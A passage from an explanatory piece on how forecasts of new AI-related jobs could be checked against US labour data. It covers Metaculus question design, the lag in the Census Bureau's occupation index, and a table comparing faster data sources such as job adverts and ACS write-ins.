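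Metaculus comes closest to meeting these standards. It names dates and a BLS data source, collects full probability distributions and compares the result with a projection. But it does not ask for gross job losses and gains across the economy, and it settles its occupation questions using the 2025 categories. If BLS creates a code for a new AI job, Metaculus will count its workers under an old occupation. The total would include them, but the occupation questions would not show that the job was new.

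### Why the census index will be late

"Web designer" entered the census index nine years after the web began. A job that started with ChatGPT in late 2022 and spread at the same speed would enter it around 2031, after the target dates of most of the forecasts above.

A new AI job's absence from the Census Bureau's index would be weak evidence that the job had not become common, because the Bureau has sometimes barely updated the index. The eventual addition of its title would be much stronger evidence that it had.

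Other sources are faster, though each has a gap:

| Source | How often | Can it show new jobs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Continuously | Yes, from the wording | An advert is not a worker, and employers like fashionable titles |
| Payroll records | Monthly | Possibly, from employers' own titles | Cover one company's clients |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Not in the published codes | Small sample for narrow groups |
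| BLS employer survey | Yearly, about a year late | Not until officials add a code | BLS advises caution in using it for trends |
| American Community Survey write-ins | Yearly | Yes, before the index does | Confidential, and people describe their jobs loosely |

The write-ins are the most promising data for testing forecasts of new work. A research team with access could list the AI-related descriptions people gave in 2022, repeat the count each year, and publish the share of workers using terms that had not appeared before. Job adverts could suggest which terms to look for. If adverts for a new title rose suddenly without a matching rise in the write-ins, that would suggest employers were only renaming old jobs.
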